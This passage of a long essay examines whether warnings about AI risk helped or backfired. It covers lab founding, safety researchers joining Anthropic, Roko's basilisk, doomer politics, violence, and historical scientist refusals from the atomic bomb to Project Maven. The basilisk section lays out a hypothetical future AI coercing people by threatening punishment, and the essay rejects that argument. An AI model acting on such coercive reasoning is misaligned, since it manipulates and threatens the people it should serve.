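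In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested, had helped DeepMind find funding and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot, a newsletter that reproduced the post, took it as a retort, because Yudkowsky had recently criticised Altman's work. Altman was there when OpenAI started, so he is a good source on that decision, but he had no such first-hand knowledge of DeepMind. The claim that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else" is hard to believe, since other people invented the technology. Alton's *The end is nigh* makes the more modest claim that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

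Some LessWrong members reply that somebody would have built these systems anyway, and that DeepMind and OpenAI are better leaders than a trading firm that had never heard of the danger. Critics within the movement answer that for several years nobody else was willing to spend so much. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao describes how Dario Amodei, who oversaw safety work at OpenAI, wanted to train the language model GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer. At the time, doctoral students at leading universities felt lucky to have ten. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build bigger models as fast as possible but delay their release to leave time to make them safe. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into language models.

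Without the warning, the technology would probably still have arrived, but some years later. Whether the delay would have helped depends on how much safety research people could have done without advanced systems to study.

### Whether worried people should work for the laboratories

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI out of distrust and founded Anthropic in 2021, promising to be more careful than their rivals. Anthropic became a third competitor alongside Google and OpenAI, which had itself been founded partly out of distrust of Google. Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports.

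In November 2025 Carlsmith, whose six-premise argument for AI risk is the standard version, explained why he was going to work at Anthropic. He wanted to help write the document that describes how the company's model, Claude, should behave. He also wrote that the kind of technology Anthropic builds has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

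He answered the charge that Anthropic makes the race worse by saying that he felt worse when he imagined the industry without it, though he was less sure than he would like. He also thought that one safety researcher could do good even at a harmful company. He accepted that the movement depended too heavily on Anthropic because so many safety researchers already worked there. To protect his independence, he had agreed with the company that it would need to approve only what he wrote about his own work there, and he planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave.

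The hardest objection to answer is that Carlsmith's name makes Anthropic look safer than it is. He published his reservations partly for this reason, but far more people will learn that he joined than will read several thousand words about his doubts.

The value of Carlsmith's decision to accept a safety job depends on who would have had the job otherwise. If a worried engineer turns down a capabilities job, the company can usually hire someone nearly as good, so the refusal achieves little. Likewise, accepting a safety job achieves little unless the next candidate would have been much worse or the company would have left the post empty. Carlsmith thought he was unusually well suited to his. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he complained that both companies cared more about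 beating their competitors than about safety. Neither man's account shows how often a worried employee changes what a company does.

By then the dispute had spread beyond forums. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and says it warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the Center's charges that Anthropic told investors self-improving AI was a core advantage, dropped a promise to pause on its own if necessary, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Three weeks before the statement, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, had taken a position between Carlsmith's and the Center's, writing that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

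The statement accuses Anthropic of much the same reasoning that Altman put to Musk in 2015: if advanced AI is coming anyway, the people who fear it most have a reason to build it first. Each worried founder who acts on this reasoning speeds up the race, which gives the next one a stronger reason to join.

### Roko's basilisk

Trying to suppress a frightening idea can also spread it. In July 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko posted an argument that later became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills anyone who meets its eye. It works roughly like this:

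1. A future AI that wants to help humanity would want to exist as early as possible, because people die every day it is delayed.
2. It can't change the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do.
3. If they predict that it will punish anyone who knew about it and didn't help to build it, some of them will help.
4. The AI therefore has a reason to carry out the punishment.
5. The threat works only on people who have heard of it, so reading the argument puts the reader at risk.

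Most people who have examined the argument reject the fourth step. Once the AI exists, punishing anyone would take effort and gain it nothing, so people have no reason to expect punishment. They can also make the threat pointless by refusing to give in to it.

Roko's basilisk, an argument posted on LessWrong, distressed some readers. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and banned the topic for about five years. The deletion made the argument famous. Other websites reproduced it as the idea LessWrong didn't want anyone to read, and in 2014 Slate called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. The musician Grimes named a character after it in a 2015 music video, and a shared joke about it brought her and Elon Musk together.

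Yudkowsky later said that he had not accepted the argument. He was shocked that someone would publicly post an idea they thought might harm its readers, and he admitted that deleting the post had been a mistake. Without the ban, the post would probably have been forgotten like most others. Instead, many people first heard of LessWrong as the site whose members feared torture by a future robot, which made the ordinary argument about AI risk easier to dismiss.

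LessWrong's two-month ban on AI in 2009 caused no such trouble. Yudkowsky announced it in advance, with an end date, and it covered a subject everyone already knew about. Someone who wants to keep a dangerous idea quiet would do better to ask the writer privately to take the post down.

### Alarm that comes too early

Advocates can also lose credibility if nothing happens for a long time after they give a warning, even if the warning was accurate. If an advocate correctly estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, there is still a 90% chance that the ten years will pass safely and the advocate will look foolish.

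In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still bring this up when AI companies describe their products as dangerous. However, OpenAI was concerned about misuse, not extinction. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who remember GPT-2 are less likely to believe later warnings.

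In 2023, when famous scientists had begun signing public statements about extinction, a contributor to the effective altruists' forum worried that the campaign had succeeded too soon. They thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, and feared that by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and some everyday harms but no catastrophe. The politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed, and the public would remember the alarm of 2023 as it remembered *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the exhaustion of natural resources. Yet the real danger might be just beginning by then. They advised advocates to say plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and to stop antagonising researchers who work on AI's present harms.

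One reader replied that AI would keep doing more impressive things, so people would take the warning more seriously, not less. The contributor called this a strong counterargument. Another reader thought people who benefited from AI without seeing any disaster would grow less willing to believe in one.

For a time, people who had expected the warnings to backfire seemed to be right. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Disappointment with the warnings of 2023 may have contributed to this shift, but the change of government in Washington is a simpler explanation.

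Events since then have supported the optimistic reply. In the Existential Risk Observatory's small surveys, the share of Americans who named AI unprompted more than doubled between April 2024 and 2026. In July 2026 Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said of the fire alarms, "You can hear those alarms sounding now" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Tegmark has campaigned on this for years, so the surveys are better evidence than his opinion. The contributor's fear depended on progress being slow, but it was fast. If progress stalled for ten years, the same problem could return, and many more people would have heard the alarm.

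Relations with researchers who study present harms are still mixed. Rumman Chowdhury, known for work on algorithmic bias, signed the statement against Anthropic alongside people who fear human extinction. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that Anthropic's safety policy has focused from the start on possible future catastrophes and neglected harm from current systems.

### "Doomers" and "accelerationists"

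Once an argument becomes the mark of a group, people may judge it by what they think of the group. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman for several days, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two board members had ties to effective altruism, and many in the industry saw the removal as an attempt to slow AI down. *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) described Andreessen's fury at the "doomer" movement. The effective accelerationists, or e/acc, were on the other side from that movement and want people to build AI as fast as possible. Their founder, Guillaume Verdon, posts as Beff Jezos.

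Both sides then raised money. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A related group announced a $10 million advertising campaign that autumn. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, such groups accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would help Anthropic. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

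Sacks has a point about the money, because wealthy donors pay for much of the movement's work, including videos. The industry's adverts are open to the same criticism. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit concerned with fairness in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that spending by both camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or push back against, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

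Advocates probably did not cause most of this opposition. Companies facing new laws usually pay for lobbying and adverts, whether or not anyone has run a public awareness campaign. Talk of extinction may have made advocates easier to attack, since "doomer" is a more damaging label than "supporter of product testing".

The split has also not followed party lines. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute lists Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders among the people who endorsed a shared declaration on AI policy. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories of its statement a rare coalition, and they include Verdon and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. But the signatories may not agree about AI risk, because the statement also accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and an accelerationist could sign for that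 reason alone.

Advocates can also try too hard to avoid making enemies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thinks many people in AI safety are too close to AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies.

### Threats and violence

Someone who believes a few named people are about to kill everyone may conclude that violence against them is justified. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that governments enforcing a worldwide ban should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre in an air strike. He meant action by states under a treaty and has rejected violence by individuals, but critics said some readers would miss the distinction.

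Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. Police arrested a man from Texas. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that the man had checked into a hotel in the city four days earlier. Police were looking for a young woman who had phoned to request a late checkout for him, and they suspected that she might have helped him. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about his mental health emerged at a hearing on 8 July. The case against him was still an allegation at that stage, and the judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, where a court decides whether the evidence justifies a trial.

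A blog in the accused man's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". His claim goes well beyond the evidence, and OpenAI benefits if its critics look dangerous. Even if the man threw the bomb and wrote the blog, many people have read the book without hurting anyone, and a disturbed person might have found another cause. The book could still have influenced his choice of target without making him violent.

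According to Wired, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff in November 2025 to stay indoors after a threat from someone who had been associated with the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI said that the man had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. These claims came from the group itself and were not court findings. But reporting a member brought the group embarrassing publicity, which makes its commitment to non-violence more believable than if it had only issued a statement.

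Prosecutors have also charged people linked to the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the community around LessWrong, over several killings, including that of a US Border Patrol agent in January 2025. The victims did not work on AI, so the killings are poor evidence of how people respond to warnings of AI risk.

These cases are too rare to show whether campaigns raise the risk of violence. Campaigners can still take simple precautions, such as repeating that violence is wrong and would discredit the cause, and giving frightened people something lawful to do.

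### Awareness without a request

Critics of awareness campaigns in general think the most important part is giving people something to do. *Stop Raising Awareness Already* (Christiano and Neimand, 2017), an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, argues against the assumption that people will act once they know enough. It says a poorly planned campaign may lead to no action, reach the wrong people, do harm or provoke a backlash.

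Their examples vary in strength. In 2011 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a joke guide to surviving a zombie attack, to encourage people to prepare for real emergencies. It drew so many readers that the website crashed. In a later experiment by the researcher Julia Fraustino, people who saw similar jokes were less likely to prepare than people who saw serious messages. As an example of reaching the wrong audience, the article describes labels on sustainable seafood that influenced only people who already belonged to environmental groups.

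The example of harm is partly speculation. The article suggests that *Dumb Ways to Die*, a cheerful Australian video about railway safety with more than 144 million views, might have made suicide seem more normal, but it gives no evidence that this happened. The example of backlash contains a likely mistake. The article says that 90% of children received the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, before a campaign to make it compulsory turned it into a political issue, and that only 33% of girls did afterwards. The 90% figure probably belongs to the hepatitis B vaccine, which the article uses as a comparison. The two vaccines did fare differently, but uptake of the HPV vaccine can't have fallen from 90%, because regulators had approved it only in the year of the campaign.

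Christiano and Neimand recommend choosing the narrowest useful audience, asking it for something specific, working out how that action would lead to the goal, and finding a messenger the audience trusts. In their best example, a publisher in the 1930s got a judge to lift the American ban on James Joyce's *Ulysses* instead of trying to convince the public. He and his lawyer arranged for customs officers to seize a copy where the case would go to a judge known for defending free speech. They had filled the book with favourable reviews because the court would consider only its contents.

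Some evidence from AI campaigns supports this advice. Siliconversations' video about sending one email apparently produced far more emails per view than a general video that included a similar request. The more successful video also had a jokey title, so humour doesn't always stop people from acting. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, by contrast, urges people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power but doesn't say how. The day after it appeared, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. This isn't a fair test, because one day was too short to influence many investors, and some of them might have bought more shares without the statement. But even an investor who agreed with every word might not have known whether to avoid the shares or buy some and vote for more caution.

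The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 is a counterexample. It contained no specific request, but its famous signatories probably made it easier for other worried researchers to speak. If people wait until enough of their colleagues have spoken, a list of names can lead more of them to speak. Christiano and Neimand accept that awareness can help when an issue is new and the publicity is part of a larger plan.

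The founding of OpenAI is harder to fit into their advice. Altman and Musk were a narrow and powerful audience, and they respected Bostrom, who delivered the warning. Advocates had also made a specific request, for money for safety research, and Musk had granted it. But few advocates were asking people not to build advanced AI, since most then thought that slowing it down was hopeless or unwise. The judge in the *Ulysses* case could only keep the ban or lift it, whereas a billionaire newly convinced that AI will decide humanity's future has many more options, including starting an AI company.

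## Earlier warnings and refusals by scientists and programmers

Altman and Musk responded to the warning by starting a company. Most people who worry about a technology work for somebody else and can only speak out or refuse to help. Scientists and programmers have tried both since the 1940s, and most of their campaigns are old enough that the results are known.

### The atomic scientists

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs had almost no say in how the government used them. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up building a bomb, and the laboratory continued its work without him. President Truman never saw the July 1945 petition in which Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues asked him not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them.

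After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and people wanted to hear them. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, describes how they organised through groups such as the Association of Los Alamos Scientists and the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, and through a new magazine, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In November 1945 they founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. It was never large: FAS's *Our History* gives nearly 2,500 members by 1948, and *Nuclear Protest Movements* puts the peak at about 3,000. But many members had worked together for years, and the press treated them as the men who had made the bomb.

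The scientists asked Congress to reject the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large role in atomic research, and asked the public to support international control of atomic energy. They largely succeeded with the first request. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put a civilian commission in charge. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, opposed it, partly because he wanted the military to keep custody of the weapons, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Congress passed McMahon's bill anyway, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says that the first draft reflected the scientists' views on research and openness, but that late changes added heavy punishments for passing on nuclear secrets.

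The Federation describes itself as "instrumental" in passing the law. It has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the scientists were the best-known opponents of the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department backed. Politicians who thought military control in peacetime was un-American helped them. The scientists probably deserve much of the credit for stopping that bill and less for passing the law.

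However, civilian control did little to limit the arsenal. The new commission built the weapons the armed forces wanted, and the US stockpile grew from about 300 weapons in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

International control failed. The American plan of June 1946 would have set up inspections before the United States gave up its bombs, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed* says that the United Nations commission "failed to come to grips" with the problem, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The scientists could testify to Congress and write for American newspapers, but they had no comparable way to pressure Stalin, and Soviet physicists could not safely have started their own movement.

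Even the domestic victory may be hard to repeat. The American Physical Society still considers the movement an outlier for how closely scientists coordinated. They also had the rare advantage that nobody could doubt the danger after two cities had been destroyed.

### Missile defence software

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a system to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. It was officially called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), but nearly everyone called it Star Wars. Its computers would have had to track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys and aim weapons at the warheads, all within minutes.

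Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which had begun in 1981 as an email discussion at a Xerox research centre in California, argued that nobody could trust such software. Its most effective ally was David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972. He joined a panel advising the SDI office on computing, and resigned on 28 June 1985. With his letter he sent eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. The core of his argument runs as follows:

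1. Programmers need to know what a system will face, but the Soviet Union would design its missiles and decoys to be unpredictable.
2. Large programs contain serious errors when they are new, and programmers find many of them only through real use. Nobody could use this program in earnest before a nuclear war.
3. The war would be over too quickly for anyone to correct the program.
4. The United States could therefore never rely on the shield, yet the Soviet Union would have to assume it might work and build more missiles.

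Parnas was a good messenger because he plainly had no objection to military work as such. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, he was the first person hired by the SDI office who was known to have quit. Another panel member, Charles Seitz, said he wasn't convinced that the software was "either feasible or infeasible". The two men debated the point at MIT that October, at an event Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility helped to organise. The panel later concluded that the software was possible if designers kept the system's parts loosely connected. Parnas and his allies had made software a central question about SDI, but the SDI office continued its work.

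Physicists went further and circulated a pledge through university departments to refuse the money. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by APS. Eight Berkeley computer scientists, including the theorists Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, made a similar promise in the *Statement on Star Wars* by Thompson, Lawler and colleagues (1985). After a year, 6,500 people had signed the physicists' pledge, including 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, later counted nearly 7,000 signers in more than 110 departments. The pledge seems to have reflected opinion in the field, since opponents of SDI outnumbered supporters nearly two to one in a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists.

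The boycott was still unlikely to deprive the programme of the scientists it needed. An SDI recruiting drive in 1985 had quickly drawn about 3,000 inquiries from scientists, and weapons laboratories and defence companies could do much of the work without universities. Many signers would never have applied for the money anyway, so the programme lost nothing from their promise. Critics interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* hoped only that the protest would slow funding in Congress.

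Congress gave SDI less than Reagan asked for, but budget deficits and technical setbacks gave it reason to do so even without the pledge. By 1993 the government had spent about $30 billion and had no shield. The Cold War was over, and the Clinton administration renamed the office and turned to smaller, mostly ground-based defences. The signers can claim to have made doubt about SDI respectable, but there is no good evidence that they changed the outcome.

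The pledge also divided people who agreed about SDI. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the concern about SDI's goals but urged "extreme caution" about restraining university research and pressuring colleagues.

### The year 2000 bug

For decades programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits. In 2000, a program with two-digit years would subtract 65 from 00 to find the age of someone born in 1965, and get −65. The computer scientist Bob Bemer had warned about the problem in print in 1971, to little effect. In September 1993 Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, published "Doomsday 2000" in Computerworld, a trade newspaper read by the people who managed corporate computers, then spent years giving talks about the problem.

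De Jager asked companies to find every program that used dates, correct it and test it. Sceptical managers could test his warning themselves by setting the clock forward on a spare computer. Some failures also came early. In 1997 a Michigan greengrocer sued its supplier because its cash registers kept crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. The warning then spread from programmers to auditors, lawyers and regulators. American listed companies had to disclose their preparations, so even managers who had never heard of de Jager had to act. The US Commerce Department estimated the country's total spending at about $100 billion.

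The Y2K computer bug caused very little trouble when the year 2000 arrived. The United States temporarily could not process pictures from some spy satellites, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Most people noticed nothing and decided that the experts had raised a false alarm.

They drew a conclusion that their evidence couldn't support. We would expect a quiet New Year's Day whether the bug was harmless or programmers had fixed a dangerous one. The people who had run the tests and seen programs fail were best placed to know which was true, but their records mostly stayed inside their companies. Lurid stories about falling aircraft made things worse, because the failures that did occur looked trivial in comparison.

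A better argument from sceptics is that countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less and also came through well. This was partly because they depended less on computers and received software that suppliers had already fixed for American customers. It was also often cheap to wait for a minor program to fail and then repair it. The comparison suggests that some of the $100 billion was wasted on programs that didn't matter much, but it doesn't show that banks could have safely done nothing.

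De Jager deserves credit mainly for getting companies to start earlier. They would have had to act eventually because the date was fixed, and other people were giving the same warning, but a large bank that began in 1995 had time to finish and one that began in 1999 might not have. Advocates of AI safety have no fixed date to point to, but they can avoid part of the problem de Jager had afterwards by persuading companies to publish the dangerous behaviour they find in tests before they correct it. Then, if things go well, there will be a record of what the safety work prevented.

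### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won a contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Journalists revealed it in March 2018. Google employees then wrote to their chief executive, asking him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. The letter spread through the company's internal mailing lists and social network. More than 4,000 employees signed it and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). More than 700 academics signed a letter supporting them.

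On 1 June a senior executive told staff that Google would finish the contract in March 2019 and not renew it. Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and in October it withdrew from the bidding for a much larger Pentagon cloud contract.

Of all these campaigns, the case that protest caused what followed is strongest for this one. Google gave way within three months of the news, even though it had a strong financial reason not to. The Intercept (2018) reported that executives publicly played Maven down as a $9 million contract but expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. It also noted that Google had not promised to stay out of other military AI.

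The Pentagon soon found another supplier, the data company Palantir, whose contract ceiling for Maven passed $1 billion in May 2025. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. The protest may have delayed Maven, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that in April 2026 more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked the company in a letter to refuse all classified military work. They argued that Google can't see how its AI is used on a network cut off from the internet. According to The Decoder, Google signed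 a classified deal the same day it received the letter.

In Nolan (2026), *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, a former employee who had resigned over Maven gave reasons why the 2026 protest failed when the Maven protest had succeeded. Layoffs had weakened staff, companies thought AI might replace engineers, and Google had closed the mailing lists and social network that people had used to organise. The 2026 protest was also much smaller, partly because many employees had never heard of it, so its failure doesn't show that a protest with 4,000 signatures would have failed too.

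### Letters from inside AI companies

Unlike the 2018 protest, which was about war, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warned about losing control of AI and named "human extinction" as a possible result. Thirteen current and former AI company employees, mostly from OpenAI, published the letter in June 2024. They asked companies to let staff criticise them over risks without retaliation, but didn't refuse any work. In 2025, California passed a law that protects AI company employees who report catastrophic dangers. The letter may have helped, although legislators and other campaigners had also been working on such rules.

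In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter asking their companies to hold to the same limits. They wrote that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", and that this could work only if nobody knew where the others stood (Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). A public list of signatures serves the same purpose as the strike website proposed in 2012. Nearly 900 employees eventually signed (Fortune, 2026), and at least one senior OpenAI employee resigned. Both companies still made deals with the Pentagon. After staff protests and a customer boycott, Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

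The largest letter about AI risk itself came in July 2026. "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow down automated AI research, in case that becomes necessary. It had 1,224 signatures within about a day and more than 1,300 when Rep. Josh Gottheimer endorsed it a week later, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter.

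The request is mild. The signers don't ask anyone to slow down now, and their letter never mentions extinction. Nate Soares complained that it was "softpedaling". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, replied that the vagueness was deliberate and that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signers. The 2024 letter, which did mention extinction, had about a hundredth as many signers, but its signers also openly criticised employers, and AI was far less capable then.

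Employees took little risk by signing a petition that their own bosses had signed. Other kinds of openness may be riskier. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who says she coined the term "pacing". In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their account of the dispute, they deny leaking to the press or working with outsiders beyond what their jobs allowed, and say their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They don't say they were dismissed over the petition, which would be an odd reason, since by their count 394 OpenAI employees signed it.

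### When refusal works

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributed the successes of 2018 to AI researchers' shared culture and to the bargaining power they had because companies badly needed them. The cases suggest that a refusal is effective when few people have the skill, the employer can't easily replace those who refuse, the request is specific, and rivals can't simply continue the work.

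Two more refusals help test these conditions. In April 2018, 50 researchers said they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared it was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. In 2026, Anthropic as a whole company refused the Pentagon's terms, while its models were the only ones behind Maven's language tools.

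| Refusal | Few people had the skill | Replacements were scarce | Request was specific | Rivals couldn't continue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDI pledge, 1985 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Programme continued |
| KAIST boycott, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | KAIST ruled out the weapons |
| Google staff, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Google left, Palantir took over |
| Google staff, 2026 | Partly | Less than in 2018 | Yes | No | Google signed the deal |
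| Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | At first | Yes | At first | Pentagon turned to rivals |

The entries are judgements, and five cases can't prove a rule, but the first three conditions seem to be enough to change one employer's behaviour, while the fourth decides whether the work stops. In Anthropic's case, the fourth condition disappeared quickly. A Pentagon official admitted that the military had depended on a single AI supplier and couldn't easily switch, so the refusal caused real trouble. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Anthropic is challenging in court, and made agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google.

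The 2012 proposal that programmers refuse risky AGI work relied mostly on the first two conditions, and both have weakened. Belfield expected replacements to come from a growing number of graduates. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) still cited the shortage of talent as a source of power. Now much of the competition comes from AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic adopted before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the share was above 90% by November 2026.

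AI writing 90% of a company's code doesn't make 90% of its engineers replaceable. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert the share of code written by AI into a gain in engineers' speed. Pistillo and colleagues found that people still set the overall direction of research and make the decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to release a model. The scarce skill is therefore no longer writing code but deciding what to build, and fewer people have it. Many of them are executives and chief scientists, who have the most to lose by refusing.

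The people who remain can still delay a lot of work by refusing to take part. Suppose a project used to take ten people ten days. AI now does nine-tenths of it in a fifth of a day, and the people finish the rest in one more day, so it takes 1.2 days. If five of them refuse and nobody replaces them, the rest takes two days and the project takes 2.2. Before AI, the same refusal would have lengthened the project from ten days to twenty. The delay has fallen from ten days to one, but the refusal still makes the project take nearly twice as long, and that proportion is what matters in a race against companies that have sped up just as much.

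This leverage lasts only until AI can do the remaining work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Companies already want to automate the steps where AI waits for people, and a strike would give them another reason to do so quickly.

Making a specific request is the easiest condition for employees to meet. They could, for example, refuse to work on a new model until outside auditors have tested the previous one, a demand that a company could grant and everyone could check. Competition from rivals is the hardest problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes leading developers who increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary but cannot risk slowing down alone. Staff could reduce this problem with a pledge that takes effect only once a set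 share of researchers at every leading American company has joined. Chinese companies would still be free to continue, so a lasting slowdown would need the kind of agreement between governments that the atomic scientists failed to get.

Such a pledge is a long way off. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed "Pacing the Frontier". The shares were probably higher among senior researchers, but the signers were making a request to the government, which is much easier than refusing to do their jobs.

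## How security practices spread among programmers

Many programmers don't check their code for security holes, even though it takes only a few minutes, often with a free tool, and doesn't put their job at risk the way refusing to work on a project can. In 2014 developers found a hole that had been in the X Window System since 1991. This software draws the windows on many Linux and Unix computers, and the hole could let an ordinary user take full control of some of them. The free program the developers used had existed since 2009, and several older tools could also have caught the hole, but apparently nobody had run them on that code.

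In *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools*, Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues use this case to argue that making a tool available isn't enough to get developers to use it. Broader evidence is consistent with that. Williams and fellow researchers tracked 121 security activities at companies with 675,000 developers. Adoption showed little consistent growth from the study's start in 2008 until 2015, then rose strongly.

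### Seeing a colleague use a tool

Witschey's team, which included Emerson Murphy-Hill, interviewed 42 professional developers and then surveyed a larger group in 2015. They began with contacts at 14 companies, where 119 people completed the questionnaire. Of those who said how often they used security tools, two-thirds answered never or almost never. To find more users, the team turned to five mailing lists for users of such tools and offered $15 gift cards. The offer attracted what looked like automated answers, so the team threw out 313 responses completed in less than five minutes and kept 61.

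Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The team calculated how much the odds of using security tools rose with each extra point of agreement. The last column below converts these odds ratios into percentages, assuming that 20% of developers one point lower on the scale use the tools.

| Statement | Odds multiplied by | Users one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| I have seen what others do using security tools | 4.46 | 53% |
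| My superiors expect me to use security tools | 4.37 | 52% |
| Security tools make, or would make, my job easier | 3.62 | 48% |
| I often learn about them from blogs and technical websites | 2.84 | 42% |
| I often learn about them from other developers | 2.44 | 38% |
| I work on software for which security is very important | 1.49 | 27% |

Seeing others use a security tool predicted whether developers would use it better than hearing about it from them did. In Dark Reading's *What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools*, Murphy-Hill says that seeing a co-worker use a tool is a better testimonial than an outside recommendation. Working on software that needed to be secure made surprisingly little difference, so many developers evidently know that security matters but still don't run the tools.

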